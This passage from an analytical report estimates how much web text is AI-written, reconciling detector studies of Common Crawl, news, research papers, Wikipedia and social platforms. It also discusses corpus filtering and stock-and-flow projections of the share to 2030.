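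Pew's 35 percent for pages dated after ChatGPT's release matches the Internet Archive result, as Bestvater and colleagues point out. The match is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure averages nearly four years of publishing and the Internet Archive's covers a few months in 2025. Graphite's articles are a better comparison for Pew's pages, since pages with a publication date in their code are probably mostly articles and blog posts. If Graphite's share rose in a straight line between its published figures, and the number of new articles was the same every month, its average from ChatGPT's release to July 2026 would be just under 40 percent. That narrows the gap with Pew's figure from 15 points to about 5.

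The plateau in Graphite's figures is also compatible with the growth that Visokay and colleagues report, because when AI's share of new text holds steady, its share of all text online still rises.

Studies of new pages still differ widely on how often people and models share the writing of a page. The Ahrefs detector labelled 71.7 percent of pages as mixed, but in Graphite's sample GPTZero called only 6.4 percent of articles mixed and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9 percent. This disagreement also casts doubt on the secondhand figure of 17.6 percent for fully generated pages in the Internet Archive study, because that figure would imply an equally large share of AI-assisted pages. Published figures for "AI-assisted" text therefore depend heavily on the detector, and the combined share of generated and assisted text is more reliable than the split between them.

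The agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the six relied at least partly on a Pangram detector. A mistake common to Pangram's models would affect all four. Graphite's results offer some reassurance, since two other detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, gave trends similar to Pangram's.

### Why Pew finds 10 percent and Visokay and colleagues find 33

Bestvater and colleagues found AI-written text on 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues found it on 32.8 percent of English-only pages in August. Both studies measured the share among all existing pages, not just new ones, counted AI-edited text, and used the open Pangram detector. The month between the crawls explains less than one percentage point of the gap, since the English-only share was growing by 10.8 points a year.

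Correcting for detector errors explains only a little more. In the earlier example, a 1 percent false-positive rate turns 10 percent into 12.6 percent.

The other team's correction didn't raise its figure much either. Their fitted model implies that open Pangram caught at least 93 percent of AI-written English pages in recent crawls. If so, it must have flagged the equivalent of about 30 percent of English-only pages before correction, three times Pew's share. The difference must come from which pages the teams included, what text they took from each page, or where they set the cut-off.

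Weighting probably doesn't explain the difference between the two figures. Pew drew a simple random sample, and the other team reweighted its results to match the whole crawl, so both figures describe the average page.

Estimates depend heavily on which pages are sampled. Visokay and colleagues set a 500-character minimum, which excludes 42 percent of Common Crawl's captures, while Bestvater and colleagues mention no minimum length. Many of the extra pages in the Bestvater sample would be short listings, login screens and similar pages with little text for a detector to flag.

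Pew may also have included pages in English and another language, on which the AI-written share is lower (20.2 percent). A rough calculation shows how far these two choices could bring the figures together:

| Pages included | AI-written share |
|---|---|
| English-only pages with 500 or more characters | 32.8% |
| The same, plus pages in English and another language | 27.6% |
| The same, plus shorter pages, none of them counted as AI-written | 16.0% |
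| Pew's English pages, corrected for detector errors | 12.6% |
| Pew's English pages, as published | 10% |

Without the bilingual pages, the third row would be 19.0 percent. In a similar comparison, Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of all English captures if they skipped text extraction, but they don't show how they got this range. They say the range brackets Pew's result, although Pew's 10 percent is below it.

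Page selection could therefore account for 14 to 17 points of the 23-point gap between the two studies, and the cut-off may account for some of the rest. Pew's setting flagged about 1 percent of English pages from before ChatGPT. The other team's setting flagged 4.5 percent of old English-only pages, or about 3.2 percent after reweighting for the extra pages it took from central sites. The higher rate suggests that the other team used a looser cut-off, which would also flag more of the text that was lightly edited.

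A stricter cut-off would mean that Pew missed more AI-written pages than the correction to 12.6 percent allows for. If Pew's setting caught only 57 percent of them, its corrected share would be 16 percent, as in the third row of the table. Nobody has measured Pew's setting on texts known to be AI-written. Pangram 3.3, a more accurate detector, found about as much AI-written text on the same pages, which is evidence against a large undercount.

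The two teams also gave the detector different text. Pew used all the text in the body of each page, including menus, cookie notices and footers, while the other team used software that tries to extract only the main text. Standard wording around an AI-written article could make the whole page look more human. But when Dolezal and colleagues tested a commercial version of Pangram on AI-written passages, it gave the same scores whether a passage stood alone or inside a web page's code. Open Pangram may be less robust, but their test gives no reason to expect a large effect.

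Pew's study cannot have undercounted AI-written text by a factor of three everywhere, because its figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is 35 percent, and three times that is more than 100 percent. The AI-written pages it missed must therefore be mostly undated. This fits the page-selection explanation, because an undated page is more likely to be a listing or a menu than an article.

A gap of 3 to 9 points remains unexplained. Pew may be missing some AI-written pages, and the other team may be counting some human-written pages as AI-written. The two growth rates suggest a steady difference in method rather than a recent error. Pew's share for .com pages rose from 5.5 percent in the first half of 2025 to 9.4 percent a year later, and the other team's English-only share doubled between January 2025 and August 2026.

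The evidence supports an estimate that 10 to 19 percent of English pages in a crawl are written with AI. Among English pages with at least a paragraph of main text, which are the most useful for training a language model, the share could be as high as a third, but only one study supports that figure. Visokay and colleagues ran the more accurate Pangram 4 only on their old pages. Running it on a few thousand recent ones would be an inexpensive, direct test of whether the one-third estimate is about right.

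### How much AI-written text people come across

None of these figures measures how much AI-written text people read, because a page that nobody has opened counts as much as a newspaper's front page. Graphite suspects that AI-generated articles get less traffic than human-written ones but did not measure the difference.

Search results are a slightly better guide to what people see. According to eWeek, a companion study by Graphite found that people wrote 86 percent of the top-ranking pages in Google Search and AI wrote 14 percent. Graphite concludes that AI-generated articles largely don't appear in Google, and suggests that this is why publishers stopped increasing their use of AI.

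Even if AI writes half of new articles, its 14 percent share of top-ranking pages doesn't show that Google is pushing AI-written text down. Search results include many pages from before ChatGPT, so the 14 percent should be compared with AI's share of all existing pages. It falls within the 10 to 33 percent found for English pages.

*DeGenTWeb* found little sign that Bing demotes AI-written sites. Between February and August 2025, the researchers ran 10,000 how-to searches, using the titles of random wikiHow articles, and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites with enough text to judge, 13.6 percent consisted mostly of machine-generated text. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the rest.

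At least one of these AI-dominated sites appeared in the top 10 for 43.8 percent of the searches, and in the top 20 for 63.5 percent. Such sites can still be rare among individual results, because each search returns many results and only one has to lead to an AI-dominated site for the search to count. If every result had the same chance of leading to one, a chance of just over 5 percent would be enough to produce both figures.

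The true proportion is almost certainly higher. The searches returned 59,046 sites, but more than two thirds had too few usable pages to classify, so they could not add to the count. The detector also misses text from newer models. The searches were all how-to questions in a field where generic advice is easy to produce, so the results may not hold for searches about news, shopping or particular people.

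## Which parts of the web hold the most AI-written text?

AI-written text is most common on commercial, English-language sites that few other sites link to, and rarest on government and university sites. The share varies even more between kinds of writing. In recent samples, a detector flagged as AI-written under 1 percent of the news articles in three leading American newspapers and 41 percent of the long posts that people saw on LinkedIn. The share tends to be high where each extra page or post can bring money or attention, and low where an editor checks the text or the publisher has a reputation to protect.

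### Domain endings, languages and links

Visokay and colleagues broke down their August 2026 estimate of 23.6 percent by type of page. The last column shows what each share would be if the groups were alike in other respects.

| Pages | AI-written share | Share with a standard mix of pages |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 26.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 7.5% |
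| English only | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| English plus another language | 20.2% | 21.4% |
| No English | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| Most linked-to domains | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| Least linked-to domains | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% | 15.7% |

Pages on .net domains, at 20.4 percent, fall between .com and .org.

The last column is needed because the groups differ in several ways at once. For example, pages on .com domains are more often in English than the average page, and English pages have a higher AI-written share. Standardisation removes such effects by giving every group the same mix of pages. Suppose that 30 percent of English pages and 10 percent of other pages are AI-written, whatever the domain. A group of sites with four fifths of its pages in English will have an AI-written share of 26 percent, and a group with two fifths in English will have a share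 of 18 percent. If both groups are standardised to three fifths English, both shares become 22 percent.

In the real data, most of the gaps remain after standardisation. The difference between .com and .gov narrows from 23.6 to 18.9 points, and the differences by language, length and link position barely change. The standardised figures for .edu and .gov are partly guesswork, because many combinations of language, length and link position do not occur on those domains and their shares are model predictions. The combinations that do occur make up only 22.5 percent of the standard mix for .gov and 16.6 percent for .edu, which is too little to rank the two domains.

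The non-English figure is less certain than the others. It ranged from 13.3 to 22.3 percent when Visokay and colleagues changed their assumptions about how open Pangram's error rates had shifted. English-only pages had the higher share under every set of assumptions. Their lead grew from 0.6 percentage points in February 2023 to 15.8 in August 2026.

The researchers measured link position using the six PageRank tiers described earlier. The top tier consists of a few hundred domains, including those of WordPress.org, Yahoo, Harvard and the European Union. The two lowest tiers hold 99 percent of domains and 70.5 percent of pages, and include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon.

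Those two tiers account for 78.8 percent of the growth in AI-written text since December 2021, partly because they hold most of the pages. The AI-written share also rose faster there, by 24 points compared with 16 in the other four tiers. Without a correction for detector errors, the gap would look smaller. On English-only pages from before 2022, open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9 percent in the top tier and 2.7 percent in the lowest.

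Bestvater and colleagues found a similar pattern with much lower numbers. In their 2026 samples, open Pangram flagged 9.4 percent of English .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages, 1.0 percent of .edu pages and 0.8 percent of .gov pages. The .com share is about twice the .org share in both studies, but it is twelve times the .gov share in their samples and five times in the other study. Their .gov figure comes from only about five flagged pages out of 669 and is not corrected for false positives. Open Pangram flagged 0.2 to 0.4 percent of .gov pages before ChatGPT, so a third to a half of the five may be mistakes.

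### News

A .com page can be a newspaper article, a plumber's advertisement or a forum thread, so studies of particular genres add detail to a breakdown by domain. The largest study of news is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025). They ran a commercial version of Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It flagged 9.1 percent of the articles, over half of them as fully AI-generated and the rest as a mixture.

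Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but the result doesn't depend much on the choice of detector. GPTZero gave the same label as Pangram to 98 percent of a sample that Pangram had labelled human and 78 percent of a sample that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. At those rates, GPTZero would label roughly 8 or 9 percent of all the articles AI-generated.

AI use varied greatly by publisher. Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. The rate was over 15 percent at two chains of local papers, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and under 1 percent at Hearst. AI use also varied by subject, with Pangram's average score at 27.7 percent for weather articles and 4.3 percent for articles on conflict and war. Advance Publications, which owns several large regional news sites, used AI in 81 percent of its weather coverage.

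Pangram flagged 8.0 percent of English articles and 31.0 percent of those in other languages, the opposite of the pattern on the web as a whole. Most of the non-English articles were in Spanish, and Russell and colleagues suggest that local bilingual outlets rely more on translation and other automation. Machine translation alone probably didn't cause the flags, because AI scores fell on average when the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. The web-wide figure for non-English pages covers publishers worldwide, so both results can be right.

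In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, but only 0.7 percent of other articles in the same newspapers. The rate for regular columnists was below 0.5 percent. Most writers with flagged pieces were occasional contributors, and politicians, executives and scientists used AI most. False positives explain little of this, since Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022.

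Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven authors disclosed using it. They also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones.

The share has probably risen since then. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran a newer version of Pangram on 1,000 American news and opinion articles from November 2026. Pangram labelled 812 human, and the remaining 19 percent is twice the 2025 figure. However, the sample was meant for comparing detectors, so it may not represent the American press.

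### Research papers

Medical journals show a similar rise. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) covers 7,251 open-access articles. A detector flagged none of those from January 2022 and 11.3 percent of those from March 2025. The monthly figures are noisy because an average month has only about 186 articles, and 11.3 percent of that is about 21. Across the whole period, the detector flagged 6.7 percent of invited commentaries and 2.2 percent of original research reports. As in the newspapers, guests writing opinion used AI more than people reporting findings. Only 6 of the 195 flagged articles disclosed AI use.

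Estimates for science as a whole are older. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates that around 10 percent of all papers published in 2024 were LLM-assisted. It also lists earlier estimates for computer science preprints (papers posted before peer review), which range from up to 17.5 percent to up to 35 percent by January 2024, depending on the method.

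Computer scientists adopted language models faster than mathematicians did, so a figure for one field is a poor guide to another. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, the most in its history. Since 1 October it has limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. *DeGenTWeb* cites earlier research that also found AI-written text increasing in peer reviews.

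### Wikipedia

Creston Brooks and colleagues estimated in 2024 that over 5 percent of newly created English Wikipedia articles were AI-generated. They set their detectors to flag only 1 percent of older articles and treated the result as a lower bound. The estimate covers only new articles, so the AI-generated share of all English Wikipedia articles was much lower.

On 20 March 2026, the English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the previous rule covered only new articles generated from scratch, while the new one also covers additions to existing articles. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's suggested copyedits to their own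 writing after checking them, and they may use a model to translate a full article. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German edition had already adopted a broader ban, with almost two thirds of voters in favour.

Some smaller Wikipedia editions had large amounts of automatically generated text long before ChatGPT. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that programs generated over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated more than a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Most of these programs were far simpler than a language model. The first Wikipedia bot, for example, turned US census results into articles about places. A date before 2022 is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text in these editions.

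### Social platforms, blogs and forums

The newest figures for social platforms come from Pangram. In April 2026 the company launched a browser extension that checks posts as the user scrolls past them, and it published the first results in July, according to PPC Land. The Decoder gives the shares of posts from April to June that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated:

| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
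|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

These figures cover the posts that the extension's users saw, not a random sample, so they depend on who installs an AI detector and on what each platform's ranking system shows them. But they do measure how much AI-written text people see in their feeds, which a crawl cannot, as 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* emphasises.

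Even within Reddit, standalone posts contained AI-written text far more often than replies, which were 98 percent human-written. This may be because someone answering a stranger's question in two sentences has little to gain from using a model.

Earlier research found a similar gap between platforms. *Machines in the Crowd?* cites an analysis of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 that put the AI-generated share at about 2.5 percent. The same team estimated about 40 percent for both Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora. The Reddit figure includes nearly a year of posts from before ChatGPT, which lowers the average. Medium's lower figure in 2026 may reflect a different detector and sample rather than a fall in AI use.

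Web-wide surveys are of little help on product reviews, which are usually too short for detectors, or on public code, which isn't prose.

### Who gains from publishing it

Dolezal and colleagues attribute the spread of AI-written text mainly to economic incentives rather than coordinated campaigns. The most direct evidence comes from *DeGenTWeb*, which checked about 10,000 sites dominated by machine-generated text and about 14,000 others for signs of a financial motive, such as advertisements, paid services and affiliate links that earn the site a commission. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6 percent of the machine-dominated sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9 percent of the rest. Since 7.3 percent of all sites in that sample were machine-dominated, these figures imply that about 9 percent of sites with a clear financial motive were machine-dominated, compared with about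 4 percent of sites without one.

Many of the machine-dominated sites belong to small businesses, such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, and include a form for booking an appointment. Others make their money from advertising. A language model makes each extra page almost free for these sites, so a page can be profitable even if very few people visit it. In a group of sites from Bing's search results, the Wayback Machine's count of newly captured pages typically rose to 2.3 times its earlier level on the machine-dominated sites after ChatGPT's release, and fell to 0.7 times its earlier level on the others.

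Sites that depend on loyal readers use less AI. Only 3.1 percent of the machine-dominated sites had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6 percent of the others. This fits the low rate of AI text in long posts on Substack, where writers earn money from subscribers.

A single owner can add a great deal of AI-written text. Among the sites with an AdSense account, through which Google pays for advertising, 17.3 percent of the machine-dominated ones shared the account with another site in the study, compared with 8.8 percent of the others. The 18 prolific sites mentioned earlier are the largest group sharing an account. Each credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 sites carry no advertisements. Their articles exist mainly to hold links to sites that pay a Russian network called SAPE to improve their search rankings.

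Editors and platform rules reduce the amount of AI-written text, though their effect is hard to separate from that of financial incentives. A local newspaper with few staff has both a stronger reason to automate and fewer people to check the result. The opinion pages are better evidence because guests and staff publish in the same newspapers. But guests also differ from reporters in other ways. Few write for a living, and many are busy people who would otherwise ask a human assistant to draft the piece.

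Some platforms have also begun to discourage AI-written posts. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LinkedIn replaced an AI tool that offered to "enhance" members' posts with a proofreader meant to preserve the writer's voice, and added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop". LinkedIn had blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments in the preceding months. Substack now has a partnership with Pangram, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

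### Choosing pages for a training corpus

A developer can use these patterns to lower the AI-written share of a training corpus without running a detector on every page. One way is to keep only well-linked domains. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of all pages were AI-written in December 2021, before the growth of 24 points in the two lowest tiers and 16 in the other four. The shares in August 2026 were therefore about 26 and 18 percent. For a crawl of 1,000 pages, the choices look like this:

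| Pages kept | Total | AI-written | Human-written | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tiers | 1,000 | 236 | 764 | 24% |
| The four most linked-to tiers | 295 | 53 | 242 | 18% |
| The top tier only | 27 | 3 | 24 | 12% |

Dropping the two lowest tiers removes 183 AI-written pages but also 522 human-written ones, more than two thirds of all the human writing in the crawl. The corpus loses the rabbit breeder, the hair salon and most other small or personal sites, and nearly a fifth of what remains is still AI-written. Counting each well-linked page from the top four tiers three times, instead of dropping the others, would keep every page but lower the AI-written share even less, from 24 to 22 percent.

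A detector is far more selective. With the sensitivity of 0.725 and the false-positive rate of 4.5 percent used earlier, it would remove 171 of the AI-written pages and 34 of the human-written ones, and 8 percent of the remaining pages would be AI-written. Those rates are for English, however. Open Pangram's false-positive rate is far higher on bilingual writing, so a developer who relied on it would lose much more of that writing.

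Some common filters raise the AI-written share of pages. Keeping only English pages raises it from 24 to 33 percent, and keeping only pages of 300 words or more raises it to 30 percent. Because longer pages are more likely to be AI-written, the share of tokens is probably higher than the share of pages. Filters for poor-quality text don't help much either. *DeGenTWeb* applied the rules from Dolma, an open training corpus, which discard pages with too much repetition or too little ordinary prose. Among sites first captured in the first half of 2025, a quarter of those with enough pages left were still machine-dominated. Such rules keep fluent paragraphs with complete sentences, which language models produce.

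Links can also be misleading, because a domain keeps its old links when a new owner takes it over. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. Of the 1,669 machine-dominated sites in the Bing sample with an archived page from before 2023, a third had been nearly empty or inactive before ChatGPT's release. Paid links, like those in the SAPE network, can also raise a site's ranking.

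Filtering sites by purpose might discard less human writing than filtering them by link position. Personal sites and those of clubs and other organisations are rarely mostly AI-written, but many have few links, so a filter based on link position would remove them. A developer who sorted the lowest tiers by commercial motive could keep much of this writing and still drop the sites most likely to publish AI-written text in bulk.

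## How will the share change by 2030?

If AI-written text keeps spreading roughly as it has since early 2025, it will be on 40 to 56 percent of crawlable pages by August 2030, up from about 24 percent in August 2026. A steeper curve fitted to the same data reaches 77 percent, but website owners would have to publish or rewrite pages much faster than they seem to now. If the 24 percent is an overestimate, all of these figures are too high. Even the steepest curve is well below the best-known predictions, which put the share at 90 percent by 2026 or 99 percent by 2030.

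### The forecast of 90 percent by 2026

News stories usually credit the 90 percent forecast to Europol, the EU's police agency. It comes from *Facing reality?* (2022), Europol's report on deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. The original wording is more cautious than most retellings, with experts estimating that "as much as 90 %" of online content "may be synthetically generated" by 2026. "Synthetic" included anything that AI had manipulated, so a real video with an altered face would count.

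Europol's only source for the figure is a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, cited in a footnote. Schick's other statements from the period show that she was passing on other people's estimates, mainly about video. In *We need to talk about data*, she wrote that some experts expected 90 percent of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and conceded that this might be ambitious. In a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (2021), the forecast was up to 90 percent of audiovisual content by the end of the decade, which she called "a really punchy stat".

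Europol's version covers all online content, including text. Its date, 2026, is in the middle of the five-to-seven-year window if the window starts with the book's publication. Later retellings dropped the remaining caution. Axios reported in 2025 that Europol had estimated 90 percent, without "as much as" or "may". A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026) gives the forecast as 92 percent in one paragraph and 90 percent in another.

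At least one executive was making similar predictions at the time. Victor Riparbelli runs Synthesia, which sells AI video software and so has a commercial reason to predict a lot of AI video. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting five years earlier that 95 percent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025, and he still expects the share to get close to that in the coming years. Schick praised Synthesia in the podcast interview, so he may have been one of her experts.

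The forecast of 90 percent was far too high for text. In mid-2026, between a tenth and a quarter of all crawlable pages contained AI-written text, as did a third to a half of new pages. Even Ahrefs' figure of 74 percent, which counts every new page with any AI text, is below 90 percent. These studies did not measure video, so they cannot test the earlier form of the claim.

### The forecast of 99 percent by 2030

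The higher forecast began as a conditional bet in *What if 99% of the metaverse is made by AI?* (Hvitved, 2022), an article about virtual worlds in the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. Hvitved called any attempt to forecast a particular percentage "a futile exercise". She then quoted a colleague, Timothy Shoup, who said that if OpenAI's language model GPT-3 "gets loose", he would bet on 99 to 99.9 percent of internet content being AI-generated by 2025 to 2030.

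The article does not explain what "gets loose" means, so nobody can be certain whether the condition has been met. Eighteen months later, Tech Newsday's *AI content to dominate online landscape by 2030* (2023) opened by attributing the prediction to "experts" at the institute. It gave only the top of Shoup's range and the end of his time window, and mentioned the condition later in the piece.

In August 2026, about 764 of every 1,000 crawlable pages contained no AI-written text. If those pages stay online, the share of pages with AI-written text can reach 99 percent only when the web has 76,400 pages for every 1,000 today, even if language models write every added page. A 90 percent share would take almost eightfold growth.

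### Other forecasts

Mantic lists a prediction-market question on whether AI-generated content will exceed 50 percent of new internet content by the end of 2026. The rules call for studies of content that is "primarily AI-generated" and name Graphite's research as a source. Graphite put the AI-generated share of new articles at 50.9 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The answer could therefore depend on a change smaller than the false-positive rate of any of the three detectors Graphite used.

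Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, estimate when AI-written text could seriously reduce the variety of training data, based on the trend in how similar texts are to one another. But similarity was already rising before the public had access to language models. They attribute this early rise to older neural networks used for translation and standardising text. Similarity is therefore a poor guide to the AI-written share.

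### The stock-and-flow equation

The stock share changes because new pages have a different AI-written share from the pages already online. If *S* is the stock share, *f* the flow share and *r* the number of pages added or replaced in a year as a fraction of all pages, then:

d*S*/d*t* = *r*(*f* − *S*)

The left side is how fast the stock share changes. Suppose 20 percent of existing pages and 50 percent of new pages are AI-written, and a quarter of all pages are new each year. The stock share then rises at 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 7.5 percentage points a year. When it reaches 40 percent, it rises at only 2.5 points a year, because the gap between the AI-written shares of new and existing pages has narrowed.

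If *f* and *r* stay constant, the stock share moves towards the flow share but never passes it. The gap between them halves every 0.69/*r* years, or every 2.8 years if *r* is 0.25.

The AI-written share of all existing pages (the stock share) can exceed the AI-written share of new pages (the flow share) if owners mainly delete old human-written pages, or if they use AI more often to rewrite old pages than to write new ones. Deleting pages at random does not have this effect.

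### Three projections

Visokay and colleagues estimate a stock share of about 11 percent in January 2025 and 23.6 percent in August 2026. The projections below are this report's own, calculated from those two figures. Each curve passes through both points but is based on a different assumption about how the share changes afterward.

| Assumption | August 2027 | August 2028 | August 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
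| Flow share stays at 50% | 29% | 34% | 40% |
| Straight line | 32% | 40% | 56% |
| Logistic curve | 36% | 50% | 77% |

The first row uses the stock-and-flow equation with a flow share of 50 percent, as in Graphite's study. The curve fits the two estimates when *r* is 0.25, so the row is based on the assumption that a quarter of pages are new or replaced each year.

The straight line extends the share's average rise between the two dates, which was 8.1 points a year. The share cannot keep rising at that rate, because it would pass 100 percent in 2036.

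The logistic curve is S-shaped, like the adoption curves of many new technologies. It assumes that the ratio of AI-written pages to other pages grows by the same factor every year, here about 1.8. The share rises fastest around 50 percent and then levels off towards 100 percent.

The 50 percent flow share is the weakest of these assumptions, because Graphite's figure covers only English-language articles. New pages in other languages, and pages such as product listings, probably have a lower AI-written share. But changing the flow share matters less than one might expect, because *r* must also change to fit the two estimates:

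| Constant flow share | Fitted *r* | Stock share in August 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 35%, as in the Internet Archive study | 0.48 | 33% |
| 50%, as in Graphite's articles | 0.25 | 40% |
| 74%, as in the Ahrefs study | 0.14 | 46% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 48% |

If the two estimates are right, the stock share would therefore exceed 48 percent in August 2030 only if the flow share or the rate of new pages rose. With *r* at 0.25, the stock share would follow the straight line only if the flow share rose from 56 percent in August 2026 to 88 percent four years later. It could follow the logistic curve only if *r* increased, because at 0.25 the flow share would have to exceed 100 percent from early 2028. By August 2030, at least 45 percent of pages would have to be new or rewritten each year, even if all of them were AI-written.

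The earlier data suggest a different ranking. The estimated share was about 2 percent in February 2023. The straight line and the fixed-flow curve fall below zero when extended back to that date, while the logistic curve gives a plausible 4 percent. But the ratio of AI-written pages to other pages grew about 2.6-fold a year before January 2025 and 1.8-fold a year afterwards. If this growth keeps slowing, the logistic projection is too high.

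The projected share depends as much on the starting point as on the curve. Bestvater and colleagues found an AI-written share of 10 percent on English pages, and a 3.9-point rise over the previous year on their .com pages. If growth from that 10 percent matches that rise, the share reaches 26 percent in mid-2030 with a straight line and 53 percent with a logistic curve.

### Can a flat flow share explain faster growth?

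Graphite found a flat flow share for new articles. The stock share can still rise when the flow share is flat, but a flat flow share does not explain why the stock share that Visokay and colleagues measured has been rising faster since early 2025.

English-only pages are the fairest comparison. Their AI-written share rose by 6.7 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 10.8 points a year after that. In the equation, growth depends on the gap between the flow share and the stock share. If Graphite's share rose in straight lines between its published figures, starting from zero at ChatGPT's release, the average gap was about 25 points in both periods, because the flow and stock shares were both higher in the second. Growth should therefore have been about the same in both periods, but it was 60 percent faster in the second.

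One possible reason is that sites began to publish more, which would raise *r*. *DeGenTWeb* provides some evidence for this: it found that sites dominated by machine-generated text typically more than doubled their output of new pages after ChatGPT's release. Owners may also be using AI to rewrite old pages. The plateau may apply only to articles, while AI writing has continued to spread among service pages and product descriptions. Finally, part of the acceleration may be measurement error, if the detector has begun to flag more human-written text.

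The two studies will conflict directly if the English-only stock share passes 50 percent while the flow share stays at 50 percent. The stock share would pass that level in about October 2027 on a logistic curve or March 2028 on a straight line. Even then, the results might differ because Graphite counts only articles that are mostly AI-generated, while the other team also counts edited text.

### What a 2027 crawl could show

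The best single test is to measure the English-only share in a crawl from August 2027, using the same method as in 2026. The same three assumptions give these figures, starting from 32.8 percent:

| Assumption | English-only share, August 2027 | Rise over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Flow share stays at 50% | 39% | 6 points |
| Straight line | 44% | 11 points |
| Logistic curve | 47% | 14 points |

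The projections for all pages differ by only 2 to 4 percentage points in August 2027, so English-only pages are a better test of which projection is right. The published range for the 2026 figure is 32.2 to 33.4 percent, so sampling error alone should not affect the result much.

A change in the detector's error rates between two crawls could be mistaken for a change in the AI-written share, so researchers would need to run a more accurate detector on some pages from both crawls and test it on text from the latest models.

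An updated figure for AI's share of new articles would also help explain the result. If that share stays at 50 percent while the English-only share rises by 11 points, the growth must come from more publishing, rewritten pages or pages that are not articles.

### What could raise the share

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token of using a language model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A single page was already so cheap to generate that further price cuts may not matter to a plumber who needs ten pages, but they matter more to someone who wants to publish a million pages and update them every week.

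Models can already produce far more text than the web contains. In a February 2024 post quoted in Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that his company generated about 100 billion words a day and all people together about 100 trillion. The human figure is roughly 12,000 words per person, most of which must be speech. *Output per frontier AI model* quotes his December 2025 estimate that an AI company might be generating around 10 trillion tokens a day. He expected a single company's models to produce more than all of humanity.

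If the average page in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl has 1,000 tokens, the crawl holds about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of that company's daily output. Very little of what models write can be reaching the public web, and most of it goes into private conversations, code and the models' own working notes. The AI-written share therefore depends mainly on how much of this text people publish.

**Agents and built-in tools.** AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could remove much of that decision. A person who asks a chatbot for an article still has to copy it into a website. An agent could choose the subject, write the page, upload it and revise it later. This would raise both the flow share and the number of new pages. Writing tools inside website builders and text editors have a similar effect, because they put an AI draft in front of people who would not have opened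 a chatbot.

**Other languages.** English-only pages make up 36 percent of the pages in the study by Visokay and colleagues, so the AI-written share has a lot of room to grow on the rest. On pages in English and another language, it rose by 2.7 percentage points a year before January 2025 and by 9.2 points a year afterwards. On pages with no English, it is now 17 percent, about the same as on English-only pages in early 2025, but it is growing at less than half the English-only rate.

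**Human writers may leave the open web.** The share can rise without any new AI-written text if human-written pages disappear. Policy Horizons Canada (2025), the Canadian government's foresight office, says AI agents and search engines could lead people to stop visiting specific websites themselves. A writer who loses visitors loses advertising income, and may stop publishing or move behind a paywall. Riparbelli mentions an 8 percent fall in Wikipedia's traffic over a year and blames social video and AI search.

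If a tenth of the human-written pages in the August 2026 crawl moved behind paywalls, the AI-written share of the crawl would rise from 23.6 to 25.6 percent. Subscribers could still read those pages, so the share would rise more in the crawl than in what people read.

### What could hold it down

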